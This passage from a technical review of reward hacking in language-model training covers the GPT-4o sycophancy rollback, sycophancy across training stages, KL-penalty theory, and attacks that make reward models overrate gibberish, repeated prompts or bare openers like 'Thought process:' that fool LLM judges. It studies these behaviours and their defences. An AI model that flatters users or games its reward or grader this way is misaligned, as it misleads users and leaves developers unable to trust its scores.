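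Some of the change may also be ordinary improvement in writing. The question-answering model had learned from only 531 examples before PPO, and it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Any training that made its arguments more coherent would also make its wrong answers harder to catch. The run with correctness as the reward doesn't rule this out, because it rewarded only the model's choice of option, not the quality of its arguments.

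### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The update also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

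In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. According to OpenAI's more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

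A modest change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flattering answer loses 0.3 points on the primary signal and gains 0.9 on user ratings. The flattering answer then scores higher overall once user ratings make up more than a quarter of the total reward.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of the good evaluation and A/B test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

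The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it was a poor check on a reward that also came partly from users' ratings. If people rate flattery highly, a flattering model will score well on both. The users' approval therefore suggests rater error more than reward-model error, although OpenAI published no reward scores that would settle this.

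OpenAI also doesn't name the training algorithm. It describes asking the model to write answers, rating them, and making highly rated answers more likely, which fits score-function training on sampled text. It doesn't say whether it used a KL penalty, how long training lasted, how much weight each reward signal had, or whether the user ratings went into a separate reward model. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no comparison run without the new signal. The incident is good evidence that a model can pass ordinary tests and still flatter its users, but it can't show whether a missing reward gradient slowed reward-model exploitation.

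### Sycophancy before preference training

Recent measurements suggest that much of models' sycophancy exists before preference training, which researchers have often blamed for it. Yang and colleagues compared the three model families before and after preference training on three tests. The last test measured how often a model protected the user's self-image when giving advice, for example by validating their feelings or accepting a doubtful premise.

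| Model | Gives up correct answers | Agrees with the user's opinions | Protects the user's self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) | 53.4% → 48.0% | 91.8% → 91.8% | 76.6% → 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | 60.5% → 63.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 83.9% → 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 (8 billion) | 50.9% → 45.1% | 84.8% → 92.0% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. SmolLM3 already agreed with the user's opinions so often that there was little room for an increase.

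OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then went through another stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded verifiably correct answers. During that stage, OLMo 3's rate of agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent, a larger increase than preference training caused in any of the nine comparisons. There is no obvious reason why rewarding correct answers would favour agreement, so the increase may be a side effect of updates to shared parameters.

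Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for the source of sycophancy. They identified a direction in each model's internal activations associated with sycophancy, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. In every family, the four datasets with the highest scores came from supervised fine-tuning. They acknowledge that this kind of evidence is suggestive and doesn't prove that the datasets caused the behaviour.

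Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Base models, which have had no fine-tuning, rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, while every later checkpoint did so to some extent. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the fine-tuned models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

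The two studies disagree about base models. In Yang and colleagues' tests, base models gave up correct answers 59 to 78 per cent of the time, more often than the same models did after supervised fine-tuning. Base models have not learned to hold a conversation, so some of them may have changed their answers for reasons unrelated to the user's objection. Yao and colleagues measured how stable a model's answer was separately from how much a user's claim changed it, so their result should be less sensitive to this problem.

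Neither result contradicts the theory that optimizing a biased reward amplifies sycophancy. Yang and colleagues studied preference training with DPO or a related method, so there was no separate reward model to exploit. A direct test would be to train one of these checkpoints with PPO against a fixed reward model and measure human approval and accuracy as the reward rises.

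## Meaningless text that reward models score highly

Nonsense exploits are a more favourable test of the claim about sampling than padding or flattery, because the initial model almost never writes nonsense. Three things might keep a policy from producing it: the policy's outputs are discrete tokens, it doesn't receive the reward model's input gradient, and it starts from a model that is much more likely to write fluent text. Experiments that remove one or two of these help show which matters.

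### How rare errors defeat a KL penalty

In the analysis by Kwa and colleagues, the proxy reward is the sum of true quality V and an error X. The error is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than any exponential function, or in symbols,

e^(sx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every s > 0

Normally distributed errors don't meet this condition, so they are light-tailed.

The proof that a KL penalty fails under heavy tails relies on the fact that a policy can gain the same average reward from larger errors by using them less often. For example, it gains one point on average if a tenth of its answers are overrated by 10 points, or if a thousandth are overrated by 1,000 points. The table shows the KL divergence this requires if the initial probability of an error of size x is 1/x³ (a heavy tail) or e⁻ˣ (a light tail), two formulas chosen for illustration.

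| Size of the error | How often the policy uses it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10% | 0.37 nats | 0.67 nats |
| 100 points | 1% | 0.082 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 1,000 points | 0.1% | 0.013 nats | 0.99 nats |

With the heavy tail, larger errors let the policy achieve the same gain with less KL divergence from the initial model, so no fixed KL penalty coefficient is high enough to rule them out. In the last row, true quality hardly changes because the policy still answers like the initial model 99.9 per cent of the time. With the light tail, the divergence needed approaches one nat as errors grow, and with normally distributed errors it would keep rising.

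Light tails are not enough by themselves. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if quality is unbounded, both quality and error are light-tailed, and the two are independent. They also give an example of what happens without independence. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on answers with quality between −1 and 1. These errors are normal with a variance of 4, and they average zero at every level of quality. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers with large errors, so as selection gets stricter, the average quality of the selected answers approaches 1 and stops there. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the mediocre answers, those with quality near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score.)

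Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, even though open reward models look light-tailed. If so, policies reach high-error answers whose quality is not low by chance, and what those answers have in common matters more than the shape of the tail.

They also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples, using errors that in most cases varied half as much as quality. With normal errors, the quality of the chosen sample kept rising. With most of the heavy-tailed errors, it rose at first, then began to fall at around 100 to 1,000 samples. With the most extreme distribution, selection never noticeably improved quality.

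### A gradient-guided search for nonsense

Kwa and colleagues tested whether a real reward model gives extreme scores to very unlikely text by searching for token strings that Starling 7B, an open reward model, would score highly. The search used the reward model's gradient to propose replacement tokens, and its objective did not favour fluent text. It therefore removed two of the three possible protections and kept only the discrete tokens.

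The best string the search found scored 2.24. Llama 2 7B Chat, the language model that served as the initial policy, gave it a log probability of about −1,340, or about −10 nats for each of its 133 tokens. Picking tokens uniformly from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 would give each one a log probability of −10.4 nats, so the string was about as unlikely as a random one.

Suppose a policy produces this string 1 per cent of the time and otherwise answers like Llama. Its KL divergence is approximately

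0.01 · (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats

and its average reward rises by

0.01 · (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.0257

The signs here differ from those in the paper. The printed formula for the divergence subtracts 1,339.70, which would make it negative, and that is impossible. The printed formula for the gain subtracts 0.3329 and would give 0.0190 instead of the stated 0.02571. The stated gain is right only if Llama's average reward was −0.3329. Neither error changes the conclusion.

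A KL penalty of only 0.002 points per nat would cancel the gain. The same 13.35 nats would allow a policy that gives only the best one in 630,000 of Llama's answers, which would score nearly five standard deviations above average if rewards were normally distributed. Training with an ordinary KL penalty therefore wouldn't favor learning the string. This supports Part B, since fluent text still offered more reward per nat even though the search could use the gradient.

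But the evidence is thin. The search covered one reward model and ran for 1,000 iterations, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that stronger methods might find strings with much higher scores. The rewards of the 16,000 Llama answers they sampled appeared light-tailed, but a sample of that size reveals little about answers rarer than one in 16,000. The plots of Starling's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were ambiguous.

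### Filling answers with "the"

In another experiment, Kwa and colleagues deliberately added a heavy-tailed error to the reward they used to train Pythia 1B, a small language model, with PPO. They treated a reward model's score as the true quality of an answer. The proxy reward was that score plus an error term that depended on how many times the answer contained the word "the". The algorithm adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep the divergence near a target value.

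Midway through training, the policy wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later its answers became nonsense filled with the word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. This happened even though the policy sampled discrete tokens, learned only from scores, started from fluent text and was trained under a KL penalty.

As with padding, the policy could reach this exploit in small steps, since almost every English answer contains "the" and each extra one raised the reward. The adjustable penalty probably couldn't rise fast enough to matter against rewards in the billions.

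The experiment shows that a policy that starts out writing fluent text can end up writing nonsense when the reward leads it there, but it doesn't show that existing reward models contain errors like this one. Kwa and colleagues also note that clipping the rewards would have prevented the collapse.

### Reinforcement learning through a scrambled vocabulary

A more recent experiment found nonsense exploits in reward models that people use. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with an attack called TOMPA. A fixed rule converted each token the policy wrote into another token before the text reached the reward model, so the reward model would receive gibberish even if the policy wrote fluent English. The policy learned only from the resulting scores, with no KL penalty.

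The researchers tried two conversion rules. One reinterpreted the policy's token numbers using a different model's vocabulary, and the other shuffled a shared vocabulary at random. They attacked two Skywork reward models. The one built on Llama had ranked first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For comparison, they also scored strings of random tokens and GPT-5's answers to the same prompts.

| Text | Mean reward, Llama-based model | Mean reward, Qwen-based model |
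|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| TOMPA, different vocabulary | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | +14.81 |

The Llama-based model scored all 800 test outputs from the shuffled version higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, so the averages don't depend on a few outliers. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The converted output consisted of programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat", mixed with punctuation and fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

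Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 13-point lead means odds of more than 400,000 to one that people would prefer the gibberish. No set of comparisons could justify that much confidence about such text, so the score must come from extrapolation.

The policy needed training to find the particular patterns that the reward model overrates, because the reward model doesn't overrate gibberish in general. Before training, the shuffled text scored −18.15 on average, well below random tokens, and only about 1 per cent of outputs beat GPT-5's answers.

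This answers part of the question about the three protections. The policy's outputs were discrete, and it never received the reward model's gradient, yet it found text that the reward model scored far above good answers. Even in an artificial setup, one such counterexample is enough to show that neither condition is sufficient to protect a reward model. The experiment doesn't show whether either condition slows exploitation, because the researchers didn't run a version of the attack that used the gradient.

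### What the scrambling leaves open

TOMPA removed the third protection, the initial model's preference for fluent text, by ensuring that fluent output reached the reward model as nonsense. It also had no KL penalty, which many ordinary training runs have, so its results don't establish that the preference for fluent text is what keeps ordinary policies readable.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues don't report a run with the same policy, reward model, answer length and training settings but without the scrambling. Their appendix repeats the two attacks on the Qwen-based reward model. If an unscrambled policy stayed readable while its reward rose, starting from fluent text would be enough to prevent gibberish for that length of training. If it also turned to gibberish, penalties and early stopping would explain more of why other policies stay readable.

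An unscrambled policy might stay readable because moving from good answers to high-scoring gibberish could mean passing through text that scores much worse. GPT-5's answers averaged 17.48 and the best gibberish 43.78, but random tokens and untrained scrambled text had negative averages. The scrambled policy started with nonsense, so it did not face this drop. However, the researchers tested only a few kinds of nonsense, and the "the" experiment shows that a gradual route can exist.

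A KL penalty that compared the scrambled text with ordinary language would also have discouraged these outputs, which were up to 2,048 tokens long. Their many repeated fragments are easier for a language model to predict than random tokens, so this estimate assumes a divergence of only 1 nat per token. At 0.04 points per nat, the penalty for a full-length output would be 82 points, almost twice the reward it received. This calculation does not apply to a run that omits the penalty, or one whose reward errors are large enough to outweigh it.

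TOMPA's scores are much higher than the 2.24 that the gradient-guided search reached against Starling, but the two results don't show whether learning from scores finds exploits better than using the gradient. The studies used different reward models, whose scores aren't on a common scale. TOMPA also trained a whole policy, while the other study ran a short search, and the outputs differed in length by a factor of about 15.

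### The effect of length

Length probably matters a great deal. Zhang, Huo and colleagues truncated outputs from the different-vocabulary attack at 256-token intervals and scored each version. The shortest versions had negative average scores. Every version up to 1,792 tokens scored below GPT-5's average, and the reward then rose from about 7 to more than 30 with the last 256 tokens included.

The researchers conclude that the extreme reward appears only when the text is long enough. But truncating the text also removes its ending, where the policy may have learned to put the most effective pattern. Scoring only the last 256 tokens would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, the truncated versions are not the best possible short strings, because the policy was trained to maximize the score of the full text.

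When answers are very short, researchers can score every possible one. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary contained about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including code fragments, emoji and pieces of words in many languages. An exhaustive search can't miss a high-scoring token, so its result doesn't depend on how strong an optimizer is.

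The highest-scoring answers made sense for the two reward models that the paper presents in most detail. A 2-billion-parameter model built on Gemma gave top scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope". A 3-billion-parameter model built on Llama scored "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to code fragments. Any nonsense that these models overrate must be longer than one token or answer a different prompt.

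Christian and colleagues then used a gradient-guided search on the Gemma-based model to find longer answers. "LOVE" had scored 4.56 alone, but it scored 9.05 with the markers for bold text around it. An answer of about 20 tokens reached 9.68 and included the words "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" This is ungrammatical but recognizably about the question, and much of its advantage over a single word may come from formatting. The search used the gradient and had no preference for fluent text, yet it still ended near a readable exploit, although a longer or stronger search might not have.

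In the exhaustive search, more common words also tended to score higher. When the researchers controlled for how positive a word was, this remained true in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" prompt and in eight for a prompt about the worst thing. They suggest that the reward models inherited this bias from the language models they were built on. If so, reward models themselves give somewhat higher scores to ordinary text, which would discourage nonsense regardless of how the policy samples or learns. This can't be a strong safeguard, because TOMPA's targets were also built on language models and still scored nonsense highly.

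### Attacks that begin with fluent text

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing the comparison missing from TOMPA. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues deliberately overtrained policies by running reinforcement learning for three times the number of steps that gave the best result. The starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote ordinary text, which the reward model received unchanged. In their simulated setting, where a larger reward model provided the gold reward, the overtrained policy often wrote high-quality answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

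We would expect this if starting from fluent text keeps a policy readable. But the runs lasted only 150 or 240 steps, and the researchers' standard objective includes a KL penalty, so the starting point may not be the only reason the policy stayed readable.

Their main method, Adv-RM, shows that the same kind of policy can stop writing good text if training encourages it to. It rewards an answer for scoring above average with the target reward model and very low with a second one. The second model's score has much more weight, which directs the policy towards answers that only the target overrates. The policy again learns from sampled tokens and scores.

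Adv-RM found a different weakness in each of three large reward models. Four people compared its answers with ordinary ones. An attack succeeded if the target reward model scored Adv-RM's answer higher but the people preferred the ordinary one. The last two columns give the success rates of Adv-RM and of the overtrained policies.

| Target reward model | Text that scored highly | Adv-RM | Overtrained policy |
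|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma, 27 billion parameters | Repeats the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | Contains gibberish in a long answer | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | Has no punctuation | 79% | 18% |

Most of these answers are readable but bad, falling between flattery and TOMPA's gibberish. A policy that starts from fluent text can reach them without the gradient, but ordinary reward training seldom reaches them in the time allowed. In the simulated setting, Adv-RM succeeded 93 per cent of the time when the second reward model was weighted heavily, but only 16 per cent when both had equal weight. The pressure towards low quality came mainly from the attack's objective, and maximizing the target's score alone would not create it.

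Bukharin and colleagues also measured how well disagreement between two reward models predicts poor quality. They trained both models on the same data, changing only its random order. Disagreement had a correlation with the gold reward of −0.05 for the initial model's answers and −0.70 for Adv-RM's answers. A developer could therefore catch many strange answers by comparing reward models, but would learn little about which fluent answers are overrated.

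The researchers added about 1,000 comparisons in which an ordinary answer beat an Adv-RM answer to the training data, retrained the reward model, and repeated the attack. After two rounds, Adv-RM no longer found successful examples. Policies trained with the improved reward models kept improving over the initial model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with ordinary reward models.

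The reinforcement learning method stayed the same, so this delay came from the reward model. The best gold reward in the simulated setting was also slightly higher than before, which a general slowdown would not explain. The result suggests that ordinary policies drift towards some of the same weaknesses as the attack, even if they rarely produce text as odd. The full procedure used three times as much computing time as standard training.

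### Answers that stop after the opening words

Policies have also learned to give nearly empty answers in training runs that were not meant to attack the reward model. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, as the judge. The judge received a question, a reference answer and the policy's response. The policy earned 1 point if the judge labeled the response as matching the reference, and 0 otherwise.

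In one run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence rose sharply. It had learned to write only an opening phrase, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct. Not every run collapsed this way.

The researchers then tested how often various judges accepted such responses. The table shows results for one set of general questions.

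| Judge | "Thought process:" | "Solution" | A single colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 73.0% | 69.6% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 69.2% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 12.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 22.2% | 4.7% |
| o1 | 3.4% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

On these figures, a policy that writes only "Thought process:" receives an average score of 0.67 from the Qwen judge that the researchers used in training. Any policy whose real solutions average less than that would score higher by writing only that phrase.

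The initial model already produces the phrases, because many solutions begin with them, but it rarely stops there. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million initial responses consists of the phrase alone. Producing it every time would require 13.8 nats of KL divergence, far less than the thousands that TOMPA's strings might need. At 0.01 points per nat, the penalty would be 0.14, and a policy that had been scoring 0.5 would still gain by switching to the phrase.

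The policy learned these discrete responses without a gradient, and each phrase is ordinary English, so an initial preference for fluent text offers little protection against them. That preference might help against a lone colon, but the policy didn't need one to score highly. The weakness is not limited to one judge, since a small judge with access to the correct answers had earlier accepted maths solutions full of stray brackets and invented tags. In both cases, the judge is a language model that issues a verdict. Reward models that output a score directly may fail in other ways, as the single-token search suggests.

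Zhao and colleagues removed most of the problem by training two new judges. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The new judges almost never accepted the test phrases, although none of those phrases appeared among the added examples. The smaller judge agreed with human verdicts on ordinary answers as closely as before, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 means perfect agreement after allowing for chance. The added examples did not cover phrases from later in a solution, such as those that introduce a check of the result, which Zhao and colleagues leave to future work.
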